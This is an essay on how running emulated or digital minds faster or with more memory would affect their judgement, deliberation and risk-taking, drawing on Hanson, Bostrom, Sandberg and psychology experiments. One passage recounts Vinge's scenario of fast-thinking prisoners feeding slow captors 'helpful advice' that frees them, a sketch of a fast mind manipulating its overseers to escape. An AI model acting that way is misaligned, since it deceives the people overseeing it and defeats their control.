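# How speed and memory would change the judgement and caution of digital minds

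## What does it mean to run a mind faster or give it more memory?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying a particular brain into a computer closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls such a copy an "em" and supposes that it would keep the mental habits and style of the person it came from. An emulation is one kind of digital mind, a term that also covers thinking systems built from scratch. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. Philosophers and economists write about emulation partly because a mind on a computer could run on faster hardware and remember more than a brain does. "Faster" and "more" can each mean several things, and the effect on the mind's judgement depends on which is meant.

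### Emulation and its present state

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, while a simulation can use any method that works. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for judgement because findings about how people think apply to a copy only to the extent that the same causes produce its thinking.

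Nobody can yet faithfully emulate even a small brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once; the best recordings covered about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and half the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. Wiring maps are more advanced. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map of the male fruit fly, which covers over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had models based on it playing video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly, since most of these demonstrations lack a full loop from sensing to movement. The startup Eon Systems claims to have joined a fly brain model to a virtual body, but it had not released the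 part that joins them when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. For the mouse, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a supercomputer model of the cortex alone, with nearly ten million neurons. Stanford researchers now want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data that they will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the plan's usefulness and feasibility remain in question. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the Zanichelli team think that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade; a human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a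 few decades off, and so does Schons in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. These forecasts are hardly independent, since Schons and an Allen Institute scientist both worked on the Zanichelli team's 2025 report.

### Two clocks

The speed-up factor, k, is how many times faster an emulation runs than a biological brain. Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind does, expressed as the time a biological brain would take to do it at normal speed. It equals calendar time multiplied by k. The table shows how much subjective time passes during some familiar calendar intervals.

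| Calendar time | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 6.9 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |

A subjective year takes 8.8 calendar hours at a speedup of k = 1,000 and about 32 seconds at k = 1,000,000. At k = 1,000, a mind lives through a subjective millennium in one calendar year. That is much longer than the few subjective centuries Hanson expects it to take for a mind to grow inflexible.

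These values of k have some basis. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, citing Hanson, notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons. Hanson treats k = 1,000 as the typical speed for a working emulation. He expects the cost of running one to rise in proportion to k up to at least a million, so people would choose how much speed to buy.

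Present machines are a long way from that. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulating a mammal-sized brain even in real time (k = 1) strains the hardware, mainly because memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips are limited. They estimate that a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, while a single top-end graphics processor has 288 gigabytes. Raising k would not change the amount of data to store, but it would multiply the traffic between chips, where bandwidth is already short.

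Nick Bostrom gives the best-known picture of life at high k in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A friend drops a teacup in front of a mind running at k = 10,000. The mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours" and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

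The calculated wait is shorter. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from a height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes at 10,000 times human speed. The cup would have to start nearly six metres up to fall for three subjective hours. Bostrom's other figures are more accurate. A mind running a million times faster than a human's gets through some 900 subjective years in an eight-hour working day, close to the millennium of intellectual work he describes.

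Seventy-five minutes is plenty of time to think, but the mind would have little new to see. An ordinary camera taking 60 pictures a second would deliver about 27 pictures of the whole fall, or one about every two and three-quarter subjective minutes. By the time the cup landed, the shop that received the order for a new one would have had less than half a second to deal with it.

### What "thinking faster" can mean

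Bostrom's example involves a uniform speed-up: every process in the mind runs k times faster, so their relative speeds stay the same. Recall speeds up, and so do boredom and second thoughts. Mogensen (2023), a longer working paper with the same title as his article, gives a simple example. Tiny probes record all the neural activity in the life of a woman called Simone, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate that life on a computer, in under an hour on some runs and over decades on others. Each run goes through exactly the same computations, so Simone reaches the same decisions after the same hesitations. Unlike Simone, an emulation that deals with the outside world would keep receiving news at calendar speed while thinking at a different speed.

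With racing thoughts, the stream of thoughts speeds up while the rest of the brain keeps its usual pace. Mogensen cites interviews by the researchers Noyes and Kletti with people who had been in life-threatening danger. Most reported that their thinking had sped up. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, felt that the car took five minutes to stop when it took a few seconds. These are recollections, and there is some reason to think that perception, at least, did not speed up. In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) describes an experiment by Stetson and colleagues in which volunteers dropped from a platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast for them to make out at rest. Falling did not help them make it out, although they later judged that their own fall had lasted longer than someone else's.

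A uniformly sped-up mind would pass that test. Human vision stops detecting flicker at around 60 cycles a second. The same visual system running at k = 1,000 should detect flicker up to about 60,000 cycles a second, given a fast enough camera.

People also use "fast thinking" to mean thinking under a short deadline. A deadline reduces the calendar time available without changing the brain, so the thinker has to skip steps. By contrast, an emulation running at k = 1,000 would have 2.8 subjective hours to make a decision due in ten calendar seconds. Since no human emulation exists, experiments on people who think fast can only be about racing thoughts or deadlines, and applying their results to a uniform speed-up requires a further argument.

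### Whether a fast mind feels more time pass

Bostrom writes that outside events appear to a fast mind in slow motion. But Mogensen points out that to any mind perceiving the world in its normal way, time presumably seems to pass neither fast nor slowly. An emulation that had always run at 10,000 times human speed might find nothing odd about how slowly a teacup falls, while one that had switched from human speed that morning would probably find it strange.

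A harder question is whether more time passes for the fast mind in a sense that matters morally. Lee asks the reader to imagine an hour of pain during which all the processing in the sufferer's brain runs at double speed. Intuitively, this is two hours' worth of pain. Lee argues that nothing in the experience itself could make it so. On his view, the stream of consciousness is a series of brief units, each of which presents some stretch of time, and the series as a whole has no felt length. If each moment t of a constant five-minute pain is paired with moment 3t of the same pain lasting fifteen minutes, the two moments in every pair feel alike. Felt duration can then only be how long the pain seems to have lasted when the sufferer looks back on it. Lee accepts that this is uncomfortable, because making someone misremember a pain as short does not seem to make the pain any less bad.

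Mogensen is more willing to allow that felt duration is real, but he doubts that it matters morally as much as people think. If time feels slow when thoughts outrun events, he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the thoughts alongside it went by more quickly. Another possibility is that experience comes in separate frames, and that time feels slower when more frames fit into a second. If a frame of pain lasts x milliseconds and is followed by a blank gap of y milliseconds, extra frames of the same length can at most fill the gaps, which multiplies the pain by no more than 1 + y/x. For pain to become a million times worse in this way, people would have to be conscious for only about a millionth of their waking lives.

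The case of Simone seems to count against Mogensen's view. Her life feels the same from the inside on every run, so the slow run should not contain more suffering than the fast one. Mogensen replies that we can call two lives the same from the inside only after deciding which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other. Anyone who matches them by subjective time, he argues, has already assumed what the objection is meant to prove. He admits that the intuition behind the objection is hard to give up.

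We can ask about judgement without settling this dispute. We need only a functional sense of subjective time, meaning the number of steps of thought a mind completes before it acts. Even Lee accepts that one person may be able to have more thoughts than another when both are in pain for the same five minutes, whatever we conclude about the pain.

A weakness of the functional sense is that there may be no natural unit for an amount of thinking. Mogensen likens comparing how much two very different minds have thought to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. An emulation goes through the same steps as the original brain, so those steps can serve as the unit. A digital mind that engineers built from scratch has no such original, so any figure for its k is imprecise.

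### More memory, of which kind?

Working memory, the few items that a mind can hold and manipulate at once, has a similar problem with units. Psychologists count it in chunks. A chunk is anything a person handles as one meaningful whole, such as the word "apple" or the number 1492 (to someone who knows the date). George Miller put the capacity at about seven chunks in 1956, and Nelson Cowan revised it to about four in 2001, though Mogensen notes that chunks still lack a precise definition. Doubling someone's working memory could therefore mean holding eight chunks instead of four, or holding four chunks that each contain twice as much, which is roughly what practice in a subject already does for people.

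Better retention improves long-term memory, the experience and knowledge a mind can recall later. It would give a mind more of its past to draw on when weighing options, including past mistakes, but would not help it consider more options at once. Retention matters more for faster minds. For an emulation at k = 1,000, a conversation with a biological colleague last week took place 19 subjective years ago. If the emulation forgets at the ordinary human rate per subjective year, it would remember that conversation about as well as a human remembers one from 19 years ago.

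Searchable outside records add memory without changing the mind itself. Hanson expects emulations to save audio-visual recordings of their lives, and to be able to afford archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Such records could settle what someone said or knew at the time. But they help only a mind that consults them, and a person with a vivid false memory may see no reason to check.

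Some of these would be much easier to provide than others. Hanson assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is right, faster hardware and outside records would be easy to provide, but a larger working memory might be impossible, because it probably requires changing how the brain is organised.

### Deliberation and caution

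Deliberation consists of the steps of thought a mind takes before acting on a choice, such as gathering reasons, comparing options and checking for errors. Caution is willingness to accept delay, make extra effort or give up some gain to lower the chance of serious or irreversible harm. Careful people often do both, but either can occur without the other. A gambler can spend a month perfecting a system and then stake his house on it, and most drivers fasten their seat belts without thinking.

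Speed also affects deliberating and waiting differently. As the teacup falls, a mind at k = 10,000 can deliberate for over an hour while less than half a second passes for its friend, though the extra deliberation may or may not lead to a better decision. If caution requires waiting a calendar day for a test result from the outside world, the same mind waits 27 subjective years.

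## Does speed alone change how well a mind judges?

People notice speed only by comparing one process with another. As Anders Sandberg writes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change." A fast mind gets an extra hour to think while a teacup falls only because the teacup has not sped up too. If the cup, the friend and the shop all ran 10,000 times faster along with the mind, the fall would seem to last an ordinary half-second, and the mind would react as it always had.

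### The invariance argument

Sandberg's remark is about time in general, but it leads to an argument about decisions. We can treat a mind as a process that passes through a series of states, where each state depends on the one before and on whatever has just arrived from outside: sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ, xₙ). The mind's state at step n is sₙ, and xₙ is the input it receives at that step. The function f covers everything about how this mind works, including its habits, its values and how sure it needs to be before it acts. Suppose the mind reaches a decision at step N.

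1. A uniform speed-up makes every step k times shorter and leaves f alone.
2. If everything the mind deals with speeds up by the same factor, the input that used to arrive at step n still arrives at step n.
3. A mind that starts in the same state and receives the same first input therefore enters the same second state. The same reasoning takes it to the third state, and on to step N.
4. It makes the same decision after the same deliberation, k times sooner by the calendar.

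If an emulation at k = 1,000 decides differently from its original, and nobody has changed f, it must have received different inputs at the same steps of its thinking. Something it interacts with has not sped up by the same factor as its thinking, so the ratio between their speeds has changed.

If f is partly random, speeding up an emulation keeps the probability of each decision the same, but the emulation may still decide differently. An emulation that learns it is running fast has received a new input, which might change its behaviour even if nothing else has changed.

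Some problems require no outside information beyond the question itself. If a mathematician would take a year to prove a theorem, an emulation of that mathematician at k = 1,000 would produce the same proof, including any errors, in 8.8 hours. A language model on a faster chip likewise computes the same answer sooner. For such problems, speed improves the answer only if a deadline would otherwise have cut the work short.

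By the same argument, speeding up a mind by a factor of k is equivalent to slowing down its surroundings by k. An emulation sped up a thousand times would therefore judge as an ordinary person would if everything around her became a thousand times slower.

### What changes when the world stays slow

An emulation that runs faster than the world around it has more thoughts per outside event, gets less evidence per thought, waits longer in subjective time for results, and gains more experience per calendar year.

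A mind sped up by a factor of k has k times as many thoughts per outside event, which should make it better at steering things. In Sandberg's example, someone steering a boat who reacts too slowly oversteers, and the boat sways from side to side. Quick enough reactions keep it on course. A mind that has a thousand thoughts between waves can correct an error while it is small.

This advantage disappears if the events speed up too. Delays in share trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, but the trading programs gained no time to reflect, because their rivals had become just as fast. Sandberg describes how oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Checking the message would have taken too long. Emulations competing with other emulations at the same k would be in a similar position, however slow the rest of the world seemed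 to them.

If a mind speeds up by some factor, the evidence it receives per thought falls by the same factor. Sandberg writes that the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor because less light arrives during each reading. Suppose one point in a camera image collects 10,000 photons per picture. The count varies randomly by about 100, or 1 per cent. If the camera takes pictures a thousand times as often, that point collects only 10 photons per picture, and the random variation is about 30 per cent. Averaging a thousand pictures restores the original quality but takes as long as the original picture did. Sandberg expects slow information, more than slow computation, to limit how soon fast systems can make good decisions.

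For a mind sped up by a factor of k, the wait for results feels k times longer. A reply that a biological colleague writes in ten minutes reaches an emulation at k = 1,000 after what feels like about a week. Better networks would not help much, since signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, by Sandberg's figure. A signal takes at least 53 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back by fibre, which is 53 subjective seconds at k = 1,000 and nearly 15 hours at k = 1,000,000. People learn a good deal by acting and seeing what happens, and this is presumably harder when the outcome arrives long after the mind has moved on to other things.

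Experience per calendar year rises by a factor of k, but not equally for every kind of experience. An emulation at k = 1,000 could practise algebra or chess for a thousand subjective years between one harvest and the next. Most of its experience will be its own thinking and its dealings with other fast minds. Sandberg distinguishes between problems that people solve mainly by learning from experience and problems that call for forethought or insight. When the experience has to come from the slow world, a faster mind gets no more of it per calendar year.

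### Fast dogs and average people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a system calculatively rational if it would eventually work out the choice that was best when it started. Sandberg, citing Russell, notes that such a system would in principle be perfectly rational if it ran infinitely fast, since slowness is its only defect. Human and dog minds have other defects, so speed alone would not make them perfectly rational.

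In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be better in some deeper way. He asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. He plainly expected that it would not, though he allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

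Vinge still thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. They would need only to have many more thoughts than their captors, not a new kind of intelligence. He also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years, so his guess is probably too high for a mind with human stamina.

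In *Genius dogs*, a post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would be a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. He argued that the answer is yes, in a sense. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer by following simple rules for reading and writing symbols. A person of normal intelligence can follow such rules, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. Assuming that whatever a superintelligence does is computable, a person whose brain ran fast enough could carry out its program by hand.

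Bostrom then extended this to dogs, as a joke with a serious point. Trainers would teach twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, and copies of the poodles' brains would run the program on an enormous computer. A bored dog makes mistakes, but the twenty would not all get bored at once, so the majority answer would usually be right.

Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, found this uninteresting. He argued that anyone who assumes a superintelligent program has already assumed a superintelligence, and that the hard part is writing the program. The intelligence would also belong to the system the dogs were simulating, not to the dogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), in another *Re: Genius dogs*, made the same objection: "It isn't the human that's superintelligent, it's the program." They are right, and this matters for judgement because a clerk who spends a million years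 executing someone else's program need not understand or agree with the decision it produces.

Finney wanted to know what a sped-up person could do with "his own native reasoning powers". He believed that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long he thought. To test this, he suggested giving such a person hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society, with no time limit, though he worried about cheating. Sandberg (1997), in his own *Re: Genius dogs*, wrote that an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". He agreed with Finney that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given period but does not improve the quality of its solutions.

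Within a year, Bostrom (1998) made much the same point in *FAQ: superintelligence*, stating that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's. He reported that some people thought the same might be true of humans and a strong superintelligence, and added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. Brent Allsop (1998), in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, objected that the primordial soup was less intelligent than a dog, yet given time it produced dogs and people. But over that time living things varied, and conditions across a whole planet determined which variations survived. Allsop's example shows what time can do for a process that keeps changing itself against outside evidence, but a dog's mind on a fast computer has no such variation or testing.

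A human mind is a harder case than a dog's because people change how they think by inventing notations, keeping notes and teaching themselves methods. In a set of replies to his critics, Vinge summarises Hanson as arguing that any mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, "though perhaps slowly". Vinge's intuition was the opposite, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument". The two sides may be talking about different achievements, understanding an idea and discovering it. Finney claims that people of ordinary ability could not have discovered general relativity, though many of them could probably learn it if a patient teacher gave them long enough.

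By 2014 Bostrom had turned the distinction into separate forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom illustrates speed, in the passage that Milan reproduces, with an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed is about four and a half subjective years, so the emulation writes the same thesis that the person would have written at normal speed.

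The guide also explains Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach. The two forms are good at different tasks (direct reach), but either could eventually build the other, so in the long run they could do the same things (indirect reach). Until a fast mind has built something better, anyone relying on it still depends on its current judgement, including its judgement about what to build.

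### Which errors does more time remove?

Extra time helps most with slips. Suppose a clerk adds a column of figures wrongly one time in ten. If she adds it three times and the errors are independent, two or more of the totals will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Bostrom's twenty poodles work on the same principle. Time also lets a mind look at options it would have skipped and check steps it had assumed were right. But if the clerk misreads a 7 as a 1 every time, adding the column three times will give her the same wrong total and make her more confident in it.

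More time does not directly help a mind that lacks a concept it needs. It also does not correct bad values. An embezzler with a thousand extra hours will probably use them to plan the theft more carefully. Someone reasoning towards a conclusion he already wants may use the extra time to find better arguments for it.

A well-known puzzle shows how hard it can be to tell these errors apart. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of ten cents first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents. It is easy to mistake this error for a slip that a moment's reflection would fix. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies, mainly on this problem, with 72,310 participants. According to the abstract quoted in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), the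 wrong answer often survived whatever further reflection they could induce, and many people stood by it even when faced with the arithmetic that contradicts it. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions can be "very sticky" even when very little thought went into them.

*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* gives a rough idea of how many such errors people can repair. The researchers set eight problems of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer, and people got 2.7 right on average. When they were told which answers were wrong and allowed to try again, the average rose to 3.9. People had fixed about 1.2 of their 5.3 errors, or less than a quarter. This only loosely resembles Finney's untimed test, and it gave people more help in one respect, since extra time alone would not have told them which answers were wrong. But some people may not have tried very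 hard the second time.

Other researchers have studied questions without an agreed answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers moral puzzles such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The order and wording of the puzzles swayed their answers. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested whether a forced delay, payment, a request for reasons or a prompt to think analytically would change people's answers to philosophical questions, such as whether someone whose well-founded belief is true only by luck really knows it. They reported that none of these made a difference.

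Results like these suggest that reflection often leaves first opinions unchanged, and some evidence suggests it can strengthen them. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) ran two experiments with Americans recruited to match the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each person rated six arguments, three supporting human-caused climate change and three disputing it. Some had to hold a pattern of dots in memory while reading and had 28 seconds to respond to each argument. The others could think for as long as they liked. The researchers also asked about party loyalty and existing beliefs on climate.

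Free deliberation brought people's ratings closer to their own prior beliefs about the climate. If people reason in order to defend their party, it should also have split them further along party lines, even after allowing for those beliefs, but it did not. Bago and colleagues point out that moving toward one's prior beliefs can be rational, because someone who meets a claim that contradicts most of what she knows may reasonably suspect the source. But the same process would make a person who starts out wrong more consistently wrong, and an emulation at k = 1,000 would do a thousand times as much thinking between outside corrections. The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from time, since the hurried group also had dots to remember.

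The kind of question may also matter. In *Rating our certainty*, Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026) asked some people to rate their confidence after each judgement. This made their answers more extreme when they rated how much they liked paintings or agreed with general claims about society, but less extreme when they estimated the paintings' ages. Perhaps thinking about one's own certainty moderates judgements only when the question has a correct answer, though three experiments are limited evidence for this.

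There is also evidence in favour of reflection. Byrd (2021) notes in *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy* that reflective reasoning has correlated with demonstrably better judgements in a variety of domains. Bago and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on such correlations, which is that people who score well on tests of reflection also tend to have different knowledge and different first intuitions. An emulation of an unreflective person would get the extra time but not the different knowledge or intuitions.

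Survey respondents who think for an extra minute are a poor guide to how a mind with a subjective year to spare would judge. In a year, almost anyone could learn enough algebra to find the bat-and-ball problem easy. An emulation could consult a textbook stored on the same computer as quickly, in subjective time, as we consult a book on a shelf. A fast mind could therefore look up concepts that somebody had already written down. Finney's average person could have read about general relativity in 1997, but not in 1905, before anyone had written about it.

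## Do people take more risks when they think faster?

An emulation with a subjective year to spare could still be reckless if fast thinking itself made it bolder. There is some evidence that it does this to people. The psychologists Jesse Chandler and Emily Pronin sped up people's thoughts in two experiments and then measured their readiness to take risks. They concluded in *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking* (2012) that faster thinking leads to greater risk-taking. But the finding may not apply to emulations, because a student reading at double speed and an emulation on fast hardware think faster in different senses.

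### Fast reading and fast films

Three dozen students took part in the reading experiment, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Week in Ideas*. They read trivia statements aloud from a screen that showed the text at about twice or half the normal reading speed. Each student then pumped up a series of simulated balloons. Each pump added five cents to a bank but made the balloon more likely to burst, and students kept the money only if they stopped before it did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Think Fast! Take Risks!* reports that the fast readers pumped more and burst more balloons.

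Pumping more can increase a player's winnings. Suppose a balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the hundredth. Someone who plans to stop after n pumps keeps 5n cents with probability 1 − n/100, so the average winnings are 5n(1 − n/100) cents. The average is 105 cents for 30 pumps, 125 cents for 50 and 105 cents for 70. A timid player would therefore earn more by being bolder. In the actual experiment, boldness seems to have reduced earnings, since DeWall and Myers report in *Teaching Current Directions* that the fast readers earned the least.

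In the film experiment, 52 students watched clips from *Baraka*, a 1992 film with no plot, dialogue or narration. One version was cut at the pace of a typical Hollywood film, another at about the pace of a music video, and a third at a pace in between. The students then rated how likely they were to take various risks over the next six months, such as smoking marijuana, having unprotected sex or leaving work to the last minute. The faster the version they saw, the more risks they expected to take. Those who saw the fastest version also expected fewer bad consequences, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Risks of ‘Racy’ Thinking*.

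These were small experiments. If the 36 readers were split evenly, the two groups of 18 had to differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the result to be significant on an ordinary test. Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true effect. The reading experiment also had no group reading at normal speed, so it cannot show whether fast reading made people bolder or slow reading made them more careful. The film experiment is better in this respect, because its slowest version ran at a familiar pace. It measured only what people said they would do, though answers to the same questionnaire have predicted real risk-taking.

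Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. *The fast and the furious*, a laboratory study of speeding in traffic, found no significant correlation between people's pace of life and their attitude to risk. This counts only slightly against Chandler and Pronin, because a habitual pace of life is rather different from a few minutes of hurried reading.

### Racing thoughts and mood

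Fast thinking might encourage risk by improving people's mood. In an earlier experiment, Pronin and Wegner (2006), in *Manic Thinking*, had people read either cheerful or depressing statements at a fast or slow pace. Fast reading improved mood whichever kind people read. Fast readers also felt more powerful, creative and energetic, and thought more highly of themselves. Pronin suggests that fast thinking has these effects because it signals a need to act. In an example from DeWall and Myers, someone who meets a moose on a running trail needs to move quickly and confidently, even at some risk.

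Rosser and Wright (2016), in *The Impact of Thought Speed and Variability on Psychological State*, repeated the reading method online with a larger sample. They analysed 263 people, who each read 63 neutral statements either fast or slowly. Some people saw 63 different statements, and others saw the same three repeatedly. Fast readers scored higher on "activation", a measure of mania-like feelings such as impulsiveness. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, reading speed explained about 11 per cent of the variation in activation but only 2 per cent of the variation in mood.

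The mood result also differed from that of Pronin, Jacobs and Wegner's *Psychological Effects of Thought Acceleration* (2008), in which fast thinking appeared to improve people's mood, and slow thinking lowering it did not explain the whole effect. Rosser and Wright found that mood worsened among the slow readers and did not change significantly among the fast ones. Activation rose with fast reading and stayed level with slow reading. The experiment therefore supports a link between fast thought and feeling keyed up more strongly than a link between fast thought and happiness.

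Rosser and Wright measured how threatening people found ambiguous situations, such as an audience laughing during a speech, but did not measure risk-taking. Reading speed made no difference to how threatening the situations seemed. This fits poorly with the film experiment, in which fast viewers expected fewer bad consequences, though an awkward speech and a drug habit are different kinds of danger. More than half of the 603 people in the original dataset dropped out or failed the researchers' checks, and nearly all the measures were self-reports.

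The effect of fast thinking may also depend on how varied the thoughts are. Pronin and Jacobs's *Thought Speed, Mood, and the Experience of Mental Motion* proposes that fast, varied thinking lifts mood while fast, repetitive thinking can cause anxiety. If so, a mind that quickly repeats the same worry might become more cautious. But Rosser and Wright tested Pronin and Jacobs's proposal and found no sign that speed and variety interact in this way.

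Chandler and Pronin took their idea partly from mania and stimulant drugs. People in a manic episode tend to have racing thoughts, feel elated and want to take risks, and amphetamine users often feel confident and seek risks while their thoughts race. But neither isolates the effect of thinking speed, because mania also changes sleep and energy, and amphetamines act on the brain's dopamine system, which affects how strongly rewards attract people. The Daily Herald reported that Pronin suspects caffeine and nicotine improve mood partly by speeding up thoughts, but both drugs also raise the heart rate.

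Racing thoughts do not reliably come with boldness either. *Spanish validation of the short version of the racing and crowded thoughts questionnaire* notes that they also occur in depressive and anxious states. Some patients describe "crowded" thoughts, a feeling that their head is full of thoughts they cannot stop. If racing thoughts can accompany both recklessness and dread, something besides their speed must determine which one occurs.

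### Thinking against a deadline

A deadline hurries people by cutting their thinking short. Experiments on whether hurried or intuitive thinking makes people take more risks have had mixed results, and research on wording suggests one reason.

Suppose a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People usually prefer the certain option. When they read instead that 400 people will die under the first programme, more of them choose the gamble. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because the wording changes people's choices even though the outcomes are the same.

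Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, gave people gambles worded as gains or as losses, with and without time pressure. Time pressure made framing effects larger, both when the choices were hypothetical and when they had real consequences. This is the expected result if framing effects come from a fast emotional reaction. Some earlier research had suggested that they build up as people deliberate, in which case time pressure should have made them smaller.

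The framing effect can grow without people taking more risks overall. For example, 40 per cent of people might gamble when the options are described as gains, and 60 per cent when they are described as losses. A deadline might make people more cautious about gains and bolder about losses, changing these figures to 30 and 70 per cent. The framing effect would then double from 20 to 40 percentage points, but the average of the two rates would still be 50 per cent.

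Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, replicated the result of Guo and colleagues and attributed it to how people search for information under time pressure. On this account, time pressure affects people's choices mainly by changing which facts they look at before time runs out. If that is right, an emulation with plenty of subjective time could avoid this effect by looking at all the facts.

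People who are made to wait before answering may not spend the time thinking about the question, so forcing a delay is not simply the reverse of hurrying them. Researchers who want people to reflect therefore also ask them for reasons, pay them or train them to avoid particular errors. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) examines several of these techniques. Delay made little difference in the philosophy experiments by Kneer, Schwitzgebel and their colleagues, but those experiments used questions without agreed answers, so we cannot use them to judge whether delay prevents mistakes.

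Delay is more likely to help with questions about probability. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) note that earlier researchers credited slow thinking with reducing several statistical errors. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "she is a bank teller and a feminist" to be more probable than "she is a bank teller". People can correct this error with extra time if they know that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

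### More time per move

Chess is a closer parallel to a speed-up, because players choose how long to think and a computer can measure how good their moves are. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games. Every player was rated at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level, and had at least two hours for the game. The researchers left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often memorise, and used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move in each position.

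Players took longer when they had more time left, when the position was complex, and when the best move was only slightly better than the next best. Yet slower moves were worse on average, with the chance of playing the best move 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute of thought. The difference was still 1.6 points after Sunde and colleagues adjusted for the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position.

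Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, which seems to report the same research, makes a stronger claim than this in its headline. Players mostly think for a long time when they are in trouble. A difficulty measure based on a chess program's calculations will miss some of what human players find hard, so even the adjusted figure compares easier positions with harder ones.

Sunde and colleagues explain the pattern with a drift-diffusion model, which treats thinking as a noisy accumulation of evidence. Let Zₜ be the balance of evidence in favour of one of two moves after thinking for time t:

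Zₜ = δt + αBₜ

Here δ is the average rate at which thinking moves Z towards the better move, Bₜ is random noise and α sets its size. The player chooses the better move if Z reaches b and the worse one if it reaches −b. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing the better move is 1/(1 + e^(−2δb/α²)), and the average thinking time is (b/δ) tanh(δb/α²).

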